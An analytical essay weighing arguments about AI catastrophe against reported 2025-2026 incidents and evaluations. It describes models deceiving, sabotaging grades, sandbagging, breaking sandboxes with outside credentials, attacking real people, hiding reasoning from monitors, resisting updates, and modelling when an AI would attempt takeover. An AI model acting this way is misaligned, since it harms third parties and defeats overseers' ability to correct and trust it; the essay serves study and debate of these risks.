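| An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, hid its abilities, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware | Tests before release |
| Nine of ten models chose, or acted out choosing, to kill a person rather than undergo an update | A scenario staged by Anthropic |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked results on hard coding tasks, and one user found that it apologised and then cheated where it was harder to spot | Tests and ordinary use |
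| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Public conversations |
| ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update | Public conversations |
| Chatbots fed users' delusions, some of which ended in psychosis or suicide | Public conversations |

Yudkowsky and Soares say the list looks just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on it is a human failing. They note that people blackmail, cheat, flatter and kill to save themselves, and that Hitler was human. They add that the behaviour is rare, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent. They argue that if a superintelligent human would be acceptable, an AI with similar morals should be too.

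That last step is weak. In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, participants pointed out that a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be a disaster. Another participant replied that this swaps the book's argument, which depends on the aims being alien, for a different one. That is a fair point about the book, but it matters less for the size of the risk. Grok's Nazism came from human history, and that would not make it any safer in a powerful system.

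The behaviours on the list are also less human than Barnett and colleagues claim. Grok called itself Hitler, apparently after being instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and very few people would respond to that instruction that way. Yudkowsky and Soares mention stranger cases. Models that talk to each other at length can drift into gibberish, GPT-5 wrote dreadful prose that other models praised, and a Claude model in *Minecraft* kept walling players into a small box to protect them.

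The case of delusions bears on Barnett's earlier argument. ChatGPT can explain that encouraging a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, yet it encouraged them in some long conversations, which its makers didn't want. So a widely used model could describe what people wanted and still do something else, though it did so in only a small share of conversations.

The staged cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the blackmail exercise, an earlier test of the same type, was designed to produce something visceral enough to impress policymakers. Researchers who search hard for a shocking result will often find one whether or not the model's underlying aims are dangerous, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

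In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with alien drives could still turn down chances to seize power. But he thinks depending on this would be extremely dangerous, and that if people ever have to, they should move to something safer as fast as they can.

Each side also accused the other of arguing for money. A successful Mechanize could make its founders very rich, and Yudkowsky's salary at MIRI is $600,000. Barnett conceded that the suspicion is more plausible in his own case, but said he had stated his views publicly since at least 2023, before he planned any company. The accusations don't change how likely the six cases were under either theory.

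### Counting evidence in both directions

Yudkowsky's own rule, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, applies to the six cases too. If they are evidence of alien drives, their absence would have been evidence against such drives.

Suppose there was a 95% chance under the alien-drives theory that cases like these six would appear by 2025, and a 50% chance under the theory that AI is easy to make nice. Their appearance then multiplies the odds of the alien-drives theory by 1.9. If none had appeared, the odds would have fallen to a tenth of what they were. One critic doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares would have changed their minds if that had happened. If they wouldn't have, the cases only illustrate a view they hold on other grounds and add no support to it.

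Good behaviour also has to count as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it is "not in tension" with their theory, but it may still be less likely under their theory than under the rival. They argue more convincingly that a model's claim to be friendly is nearly worthless as evidence, because developers train it over and over until it says so, and it will then say so whatever is going on inside. That reasoning applies less well to the millions of varied tasks that models do every day, many of them unlike anything in training. The training could also have failed, or worked only at great expense, and it did neither.

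The rule is just as awkward for Barnett and colleagues. They treat the lack of plots as evidence of safety and the failures as proof of human-like drives, so they count nearly everything that has happened in their favour. An incident that could count against them should be something like an AI breaking rules on a large scale to reach a goal in a way nobody intended. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which happened after their essay, partly fits that description. It was not an attempt to take over the world, but anyone who counts months without incidents as evidence of safety should count that month as evidence against it.

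### Whether the theory can be tested

The title of the Mechanize essay refers to a more general complaint, that a theory of how training shapes AI can't be tested if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues say such a theory should also predict something about the weaker systems that come first. They don't demand that anyone produce a hostile superintelligence as proof. They compare the untestable theory to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

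The cookie example shows that a harmful explanation needs evidence. However, people know how rarely colleagues poison each other, and they have no comparable knowledge of minds more capable than their own. The example also leaves out training, so a better comparison would be a colleague who brings cookies every day while standing for election as head of the department. It would still be silly to suspect him of murder, but the cookies are weak evidence of how he will behave once he has won.

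Some defenders of the pessimists reply that an ending can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. A player who faces Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't foresee its moves but can be sure of losing. Barnett had already objected in 2024 that this comparison assumes what the argument was supposed to establish, that AI will be a single opponent that wants to win a game in which people must lose. Another critic preferred the example of an asteroid, where an astronomer who knows that one will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky beforehand.

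Kokotajlo answered that a theory can be tested only against a rival. Pessimists did make risky predictions when most people doubted that general AI would come in their lifetimes, and these have held up well. They have no early prediction to test against someone who expects the same kind of AI and a good outcome, but neither does that optimist. His opponent Martin Randall thought the two sides were not in equal positions. If one person says that Jesus will return and another says that he won't, he argued, events could prove the second person wrong tomorrow but could never prove the first wrong. Kokotajlo replied that each day without a return still counts a little against the first.

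He seems right that the complaint applies to both theories. But if nothing observed so far distinguishes them, observation can't justify extreme confidence in either. Barnett understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of extinction this century above 80% unless the world pauses AI development, and that figure has to rest on theory.

The theory relies heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and humans went on to invent birth control. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, AI will end up wanting things that merely went along with good results in training. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution shapes minds only crudely, because it can alter only the genome, which contains nothing of what a person learns in life, whereas neural network training adjusts every connection directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison.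 A child raised where everyone regards lending at interest as wrong will very probably come to think so too.

One critic of the essay thought this missed the problem. Many different goals produce the same behaviour in training, so however finely a method can adjust a network, the training data can't show which goal it has learned. The sponsor's assistant in Bostrom's story would have behaved as required throughout training. Still, models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so human ideas of kindness and honesty are at least available to them, whereas animals had no concept of genetic fitness while selection was shaping them. The comparison with evolution is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it hardly justifies an estimate of 80%.

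### Nobody outside the companies knows why models behave well

Knowing what causes good behaviour would help in judging whether it will last. In May 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier argued with Ruthenis about what current systems can reveal, pointed out that the public has very little confirmed information on this. Anthropic's models mostly follow the company's "constitution", a document about how they should behave, and OpenAI's mostly follow a similar specification. But outsiders don't know which parts of the training cause this or make it worse. Greenblatt thought one could piece together a rough picture from rumours and private information. He wanted companies to publish more, though he recognised that going first was probably against their commercial interest.

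Anthropic published a partial answer almost immediately afterwards. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in staged tests. They considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, but concluded that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. When a test gave the model tools and placed it in a dramatic plot, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from human writing, much of it presumably science fiction, about how an AI behaves in such a story. In one test, it behaved better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude.

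The blackmail doesn't fit neatly into either side's account of the six incidents. It came from people's stories about machines, so its origin was human, but it wasn't the ordinary human failing that Barnett and colleagues describe.

The team first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists temptations very like those in the tests, but the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user rather than the AI faces a moral dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well and carried over better to other situations. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

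These results are hard to reconcile with the confident claim by Barnett and colleagues that "you do get what you train for". Training that seemed barely relevant improved behaviour far more than direct practice at it, which helped little. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on situations close to a test can reduce misbehaviour on the test without reducing it much elsewhere, which makes the problem harder to see. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

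The less likely later systems are to resemble present ones, the less a record of good behaviour tells us about them. Someone who doesn't know why a model behaves well has little basis for saying which changes would leave the cause intact. People who commented on Greenblatt's point suggested that the cause might not survive a new design or training method, or the ability of models to modify themselves or escape oversight permanently. One commenter proposed measuring how long an AI stays aligned while it works, and only giving it tasks shorter than that.

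Claude 4 was a small test of this kind of projection. Safety training that had been good enough for a chatbot was no longer good enough once the same family of models could take actions, much as Kokotajlo had feared. But the models were still weak enough for testers to catch the problem, and Anthropic's later models did much better, as Barnett had expected.

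## What tests of the systems of 2025 and 2026 found

When Barnett and Kokotajlo argued about goal-directed AI in 2024, they had hardly any to examine. By 2026 companies and governments were testing agents that worked for hours on hard problems. In June of that year Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, which it had found in behavioural tests to be roughly level with the earlier Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other Claude model.

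In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a set of hacking exercises. The model targeted people who had nothing to do with the exercises (AISI, 2026). It tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real damage.

To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers did similar things, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

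Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's misconduct as important evidence of bad alignment even if the model thought nobody involved was real. This seems right, because a model that conveniently concludes that its victims don't exist could do so outside a test too.

Anthropic found four more incidents in its own records, all in hacking tests that one outside partner had built. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. To look for other incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and Claude found nothing else as serious. This is less reassuring than the number of transcripts suggests, because Claude might overlook the same things as a reviewer that it overlooked during the tests.

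In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because of the incidents. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, based partly on the company's experience with its earlier models. The limitations it listed included the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale. If they can, experience with earlier models is a poor guide to the next one.

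### Fewer violations, more suspicion

The next results were much better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran before releasing that model in November. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks. Most could be solved only by breaking out, so the right choice was usually to leave the task unsolved. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

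It also ran a separate audit for *test awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being evaluated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined transcripts of its behaviour, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a definite choice.

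| Model | Tasks in which it used outside credentials or files | Audit transcripts in which test awareness influenced a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 broke the limits least often and was also the most alert to being tested. In AISI's own tests, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

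Anthropic and AISI studied the July attack and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic may have trained the bad conduct out of its models, or the newer ones may be better at noticing when they are being checked.

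The figures in the table suggest that awareness was not the main cause of the improvement. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were almost equally aware, yet Mythos 5.1 broke the limits about six times as often. Even if awareness prevented every violation wherever it influenced a choice, a rise in awareness from 35% to 43% would have lowered the violation rate only from 21% to about 18%, and the actual rate fell to 3.1%. The comparison is rough, because the audit and the sandbox test put the models in different situations, and a model may be far more suspicious in one than in the other.

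Anthropic could settle the matter by measuring how much its models' behavior changes when they suspect they are being tested. cheema complains that the company offers almost no estimate of the direction or size of this effect for Mythos 5.2. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so the company presumably wants this information.

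### What a clean result is worth

Test awareness weakens the evidence from good results by a calculable amount. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 30% of scenarios when it doesn't suspect a test, an aligned model misbehaves in 1%, and both always behave well when they do suspect one. If neither ever suspects a test, the misaligned model has a 70% chance of behaving well in a given scenario and the aligned model has a 99% chance. Good behavior in one scenario therefore multiplies the odds that a model is misaligned by 70/99, or about 0.71.

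Now suppose both models suspect a test in 96% of scenarios. The misaligned model misbehaves in 30% of the remaining 4%, or 1.2% of all scenarios, and the aligned model misbehaves in 0.04%. The chance of a clean result is then 98.8% for the misaligned model and 99.96% for the aligned one, so a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is misaligned by 0.99.

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | One clean result multiplies the odds by | Ten clean results multiply them by | A 10% estimate after ten clean results |
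|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 1.8% |
| 96% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 9.0% |

At 96% suspicion it would take about 300 clean results to lower the estimate as far as ten would without suspicion.

Misbehaviour is equally strong evidence of misalignment however often a model suspects it is being tested, though suspicion makes it rarer. The misaligned model is 30 times as likely to misbehave as the aligned one when neither suspects a test (30% against 1%), and still 30 times as likely when both suspect one 96% of the time (1.2% against 0.04%). In either case, one violation raises a 10% estimate that a model is misaligned to 77%. People who test a suspicious model should therefore give a rare violation much more weight than a long list of passes, which is hard to do when a company reports its results as a single low percentage.

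The bottom row of the table is a limiting case because AISI's 96% counts cases where the model *considered* that it might be in a test, which is weaker than believing it. A model can mention the possibility and then act as it would have otherwise. The middle row may be nearer the truth because it uses the 43% from Anthropic's audit, where awareness did influence a choice. However, nobody has published how often that influence was for the better.

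The calculation also assumes that a model always behaves better when it suspects a test. The opposite seems to have happened in the July attack, when Mythos 5 argued that its targets were part of the test and attacked them. The effect of suspicion may depend on what the model thinks the tester wants.

### Learning what the grader wants

Companies now teach models much of what they can do through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that a model attempts a task hundreds of times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens every route that led to a correct one. Because the program checks only the answer, training reinforces cheating that produces a correct answer as much as it reinforces honest work. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment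 in which the company Goodfire gave models mathematical puzzles and a file of the answers, and told them not to open the file. After ordinary training, they opened it almost every time.

A model trained like this might learn a particular trick for each task. It might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the *grader*, the automatic process that scores it, will reward, and then doing that. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeker behaves the same as a model that does what its developers intend.

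To separate the two, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gave models false beliefs about their graders. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

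The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so late in training the model's honesty depended largely on what it thought would earn a reward.

The same thing happened with harmless preferences about coding style. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, training made little difference, so the model had not simply become easier to influence. Højmark and colleagues also compared an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with one trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 points on average and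 the cheating model's by 86.

The researchers used documents to convey the grader's wishes because a model that read about them in its instructions might recognise a trap. Some models still did. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Tests for reward-seeking thus share a weakness with other tests, which is that models can recognise them.

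The o3 result may not hold for all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. That was one person's course project, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the details of the training. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that companies normally add, though Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods would remove the trait.

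### Why more varied training might make it worse

Developers usually try to stop a model from learning narrow tricks by giving it more varied tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training and others die out. The account predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as reward-seeking.

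Suppose a training run has 1,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 chances to be rewarded if there are ten kinds, but only ten if there are 100. Working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 1,000 attempts either way, so greater variety favors it over such tricks. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the tasks are varied enough. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

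But doing what the developers intended also works on every kind of task, so variety should favour that too. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes, and there reward-seeking earns more. The harm from variety therefore depends on how many tasks have faulty graders. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a September 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, reports that after the Hugging Face break-in many of the industry's training tasks turned out to be malformed or impossible to solve honestly.

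The essay also describes an Anthropic experiment from August, in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated constantly. But on moral questions unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary Claude model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only when the researchers led it to think it was being graded.

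This is good news about the effects of bad training, because in a related 2025 experiment, training a model to write insecure code made it immoral in general. It also makes test results harder to interpret. A model like Hacker Opus would probably cheat on a hacking test and do very well on an ethics test, because in each case it would do what the examiners seemed to want. Højmark and colleagues worry about what such a model does when nobody is grading it. Hacker Opus went on behaving decently, but nobody has tested it, or could test it, with a real chance to seize power.

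### When models stop writing down what they do

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both drew some hope from the fact that people can read what a model writes as it reasons. That text can be revealing. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

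But models don't always write down the reasons for their actions. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but wrote about the grader in only 30–32%, so they sometimes acted to please it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Booth reports that models that suspect they are being watched can be selective about what they write, and that they can increasingly do the work without writing it down.

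AI agents seem to be getting harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests to track several properties that let monitors catch an agent doing something wrong. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Barnett's prediction so far

Models have become much more goal-directed, as Barnett expected. The Hindustan Times reports that in OpenAI's summer tests, large numbers of agents organised themselves without instructions and worked together for days.

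He also expected them to stay about as willing to accept correction, and the record on this is mixed. The prediction has held up fairly well if correction means shutdown. As Booth emphasises, the models in the summer's incidents were cheating to raise their test scores, not to keep themselves running. But the OpenAI agents also tried to hide their cheating, because they expected a human scorer to disqualify them. People can correct only what they notice, so a model that hides what it does is harder to correct even if it would accept being shut down. In this wider sense, the models of mid-2026 were less correctable than GPT-4, and the prediction failed for them.

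Barnett can point out that Anthropic's violation rate then fell from 39% to 3.1% within five months, as one would hope if trouble appears early enough for people to learn from it. Kokotajlo can reply that problems became less mild as agents got better at working over long periods, as he had feared, and that the evidence of repair comes from tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. The 2026 results fit both accounts better than they fit the view that alignment has been easy all along.

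### How one person's estimate changed

In 2025, one writer put the probability of AI catastrophe at 3.38%, and in 2026 raised it to 17.42%. The calculation starts from eleven claims that would each make catastrophe unlikely if true, such as that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence. The writer estimates the probability that each claim is false and multiplies these together to get an "inside view", which rose from 37.5% to 42.2% over the year.

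In the year's incidents, models broke into other people's databases while admitting that it was wrong, which made the writer slightly less confident that greater intelligence brings better morals. But the incidents were visible and did limited harm, and companies and officials reacted. The writer now estimates a 30% chance that people would notice a misaligned general AI and stop it in time, which is higher than before.

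Most of the increase had another cause. In 2025 the writer had cut the inside view to less than a tenth of its size, partly out of deference to industry insiders who had seemed unworried. In 2026 the writer dropped that adjustment and instead averaged the inside view with the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050, giving the superforecasters a weight of 60%:

> 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

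Applying the new method to the old inside view gives 15.5%. The past year's evidence therefore accounts for about two of the fourteen points, and the change of method accounts for the other twelve.

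## Whether one threshold would be the decisive signal

Waiting for a single decisive event before judging the danger works only if the danger begins at that point, people can tell that they have reached it, and they still have time to respond. The usual candidate is the arrival of AI that is both general and strongly goal-directed. Until then people could largely discount how AI systems behave, and afterwards they would know the danger was real. Anyone who finds the existing evidence thin might prefer to wait. A year of break-ins and test results, for example, moved one careful writer's estimate by only about two points.

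### Being competent and being able to take control

General goal-directed competence is different from the *takeover threshold*, the point at which an AI system, or a group of them, could seize control if it tried. Capable adults have general abilities and pursue goals for years, but hardly any could seize control of a country. An AI with the same abilities would have the advantage of being able to run as a million copies, but a million clever, disloyal employees wouldn't necessarily succeed either. A group of systems might also reach the takeover threshold while each still had serious gaps in its abilities, if together they were good enough at hacking and persuasion. Ruthenis came to accept that something like this is possible.

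The takeover threshold also depends on the world outside the model. It falls when companies and armies hand more decisions to AI, and it rises when they secure their computers. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, stresses that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over. Kraus points out that people could build a better defence at each obstacle Sable overcomes, such as stricter security at biology laboratories. So an unchanged model might be unable to take over in 2026 but able to in 2030, and tests of the model alone would not reveal the difference.

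In the story, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training. A real model helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and nothing like the rest of the story has happened in the weeks since. Evidently, an AI can be brilliant at mathematics without having the power to take control.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on the takeover threshold. They call the period when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals "Before", and the period when it would succeed if it tried "After". *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of the book's online supplement, sets out the argument most fully, roughly as follows.

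1. Developers can safely run a test only if they would survive its failure, so they can test alignment only on systems from Before.
2. A system from After has an option that the tested systems lacked, because it can see a realistic way to take control.
3. Nobody can fake that option convincingly.
4. Any conclusion about how the later system will behave therefore relies on a theory of how minds change as they grow more powerful, and nobody can test that theory in the conditions that matter.
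5. Theories about complicated systems often fail the first time people apply them in very different conditions.
6. Developers therefore have to get alignment right the first time it counts, and they understand AI far too poorly to do that.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second step with a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople are watching Bob and can still beat him up or deny him the real job, so you would learn little from his good conduct about what he would do with an army.

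The third step addresses the suggestion that researchers make a weaker AI believe it could take over and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this is, for that reason, not the AI that matters. Being told you have a weapon also differs from having built it yourself and understanding it in detail. They allow that a good enough theory of cognition could let researchers read an AI's mind and predict how it would react to a real opportunity, but the prediction would be only as good as the theory.

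Their example of a theory that fails in new conditions comes from physics. In it, aliens offer Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, and will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's mechanics, which predicts almost everything they can measure. A regulator would have to refuse the offer because of tiny anomalies, such as a slight unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and the scientists would think this very unfair. But the regulator would be right, because Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light.

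Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by about three parts in ten million for the fastest spacecraft so far. It gives a figure 19% too low at half the speed of light, and about a twelfth of the true energy at 99%. Because the error grows smoothly, scientists who could test at higher and higher speeds would discover it long before they staked the Earth on a delivery. The scientists in the example can test only at low speeds. Whether the comparison favours Yudkowsky and Soares therefore depends on whether AI developers can test systems at intermediate levels of capability.

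Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had described two similar problems in 2022. He named one after King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and learns what they think of him only once he has no power. Similarly, people can watch how AI systems behave only while people are in charge. He compared the other to studying human medicine using only laboratory mice, because AI systems at the time were too weak to deceive their supervisors in the way he feared.

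Karnofsky expected the mouse problem to be temporary, although he worried that developers would have little time to study better subjects once they had them. The problem has largely gone away, because the agents of 2026 hide their cheating without being taught to, which lets researchers study real deception. The King Lear problem remains, and it is essentially the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

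### Whether gradual progress closes the gap

After the book came out in 2025, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to the story about Bob. He wrote that there would really be many generations of Bobs. The first would do short, well-defined tasks. Later ones would do an intern's job, then a senior employee's, then manage teams of other Bobs, and one might become the real mayor of a town and then govern a province. Barak argued that for the story to end as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while failing at other things, until people made one dictator of the world.

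Barak thought this possible but very unlikely. He expected an AI's tendency to act covertly to grow, shrink or stay level from one generation to the next, and expected people to notice it well before it could be fatal. But he wasn't predicting a good outcome, because people might explain away a series of worsening failures, which he described as having many shots and missing them all.

Yudkowsky had already addressed gradual progress at the start of the same discussion. He wrote that the gap lies between failures people can learn from and failures that kill everyone who might have learned. Even if the move from one to the other is smooth, lessons from the early failures still need to hold in the later conditions.

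That is true, but it holds for any new use of any technology. One participant in the discussion remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The argument needs a reason why this move is risky, and the proposed reason is that the AI's incentives change. Whatever its aims, an AI has little reason to rebel when it would certainly lose, but if its aims are bad, it has a reason once it would certainly win. Barak's side can accept this and still think that bad aims would come to light earlier through smaller misdeeds, since a badly aligned AI might want to do other things besides taking over the world.

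Greenblatt described a case in which AI systems can reliably hide their scheming before they are capable enough to take over. Suppose they can hide it from capability level 6 upwards and can take over at level 9. Researchers would then catch only schemers at level 5 or below, but whatever they learned would have to work at level 9. The schemers they caught would also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding. Greenblatt called this example relatively pessimistic and expected researchers to be able to study something reasonably close to the real problem beforehand, but he worried that they might have to do it in a great hurry.

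A co-author of one of Barak's papers on scheming was less hopeful, arguing that as models get better at recognising tests and receive more safety training, the rate of observed misbehaviour will fall to zero by default, which will look like progress. The results of 2026 partly support both views. The intrusions in July were visible failures, larger than any before them, as Barak would expect. Afterwards the violation rate in Anthropic's sandbox fell steeply while its models became more suspicious of tests, although that suspicion was probably not the main cause.

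Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize deny that there is a sharp line between Before and After. They place Microsoft between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world, since nobody can simply switch it off, but it can't wipe out humanity either. They expect AI to pass through a long period of similar, middling power, during which people can see problems and correct them. In their view, genetic engineering would work the same way. After many generations it might produce people who could easily defeat everyone else, but society would have had plenty of chances to adjust to their less powerful predecessors.

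Microsoft is a good example of middling power but a poor guide to what happens at the highest levels of power. The company mostly obeys courts and regulators, but that is little evidence of how it would act if no court could touch it. The example does show that Yudkowsky and Soares need to say how long the middle period will last. Kraus similarly complains that they don't explain why they expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI too powerful to stop. People will probably learn a lot from the middle period if it lasts twenty years, but they may learn very little if it lasts three months.

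*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, proposes a way to use the middle period. Developers would build AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take a human expert twelve months, then ask it to build a system that is trustworthy on tasks that take twenty-four months. That system would build the next, and so on. This way, developers would not have to align a superintelligence themselves, and no system would have to align one much smarter than itself.

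On this plan, developers don't need to start with an AI that passes what the reply calls the "god emperor test", meaning that it would leave democratic institutions in charge even if given absolute power. Most people would fail this test. The writer recalls a kind and apparently ethical college friend who said that, given the choice, he would kill everyone alive and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Developers would start with a system good enough for research and hope that it leads, after many steps, to one that passes.

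Smaller steps also mean more steps. If each of fifty hand-overs had a 99% chance of producing a successor as trustworthy as the system that built it, the whole chain would have a 61% chance of success. The plan therefore needs each generation to repair the previous one's faults as well as avoid adding new ones. Its defender expects this, arguing that systems that follow instructions well will be good at building systems that follow them better. A critic replied that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where a program can detect the cheating, and asked who would catch it in alignment research, where nobody can easily check the answer.

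### An AI that tries too soon

An AI with a small chance of taking over might still try. The attempt would probably fail and give people a warning. Suppose five successive generations of a badly aligned AI had a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90% chance of taking over. Ability rises steadily, but the amount of warning depends on how good the odds must be before the AI acts.

| The AI acts once its chance of success reaches | Generation that makes the first attempt | Chance that the attempt fails and people get a warning |
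|---|---|---|
| 1% | first | 99% |
| 20% | third | 80% |
| 50% | fourth | 50% |
| 90% | fifth | 10% |

How long an AI would wait depends on what it expects from waiting. If it would lose everything by failing, it does best to attempt a takeover once its chance of success exceeds the value of continuing to behave divided by the value of winning. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that has different aims gains little by waiting, so it might act at a 10% chance of success. An AI that expects its successors to share its aims can leave the takeover to them. Greenblatt raised this possibility with Barak, who thought it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over and also identify with models that don't exist yet.

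Barak had another reason to expect a warning. Companies will run many copies of many models, and some would slip up. If each of 500 copies independently had a 1% chance of giving itself away, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did. But copies of one model tend to reason alike, so the real figure would be lower.

Kokotajlo, who also expects fairly continuous progress, described the warning that would reassure him. An AI would scheme against the company that made it, take over its data centre or win its leaders' trust, and cause more trouble before someone caught it and shut it down. If this happened several times before any AI could actually win, he thought people would have real chances to learn. But he didn't expect it to happen even once, because he thought progress would be too fast.

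Another participant asked whether developers could provoke an early attempt. Suppose an AI's chance of success starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will act once it believes the chance is 23%. If its developers convince it that the chance is five points higher than it is, it will act on day 18, when the true chance is 18%. The developers would learn what the AI wanted, but only by accepting an 18% risk of losing everything, so this is hardly a usable test.

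### No fire alarm

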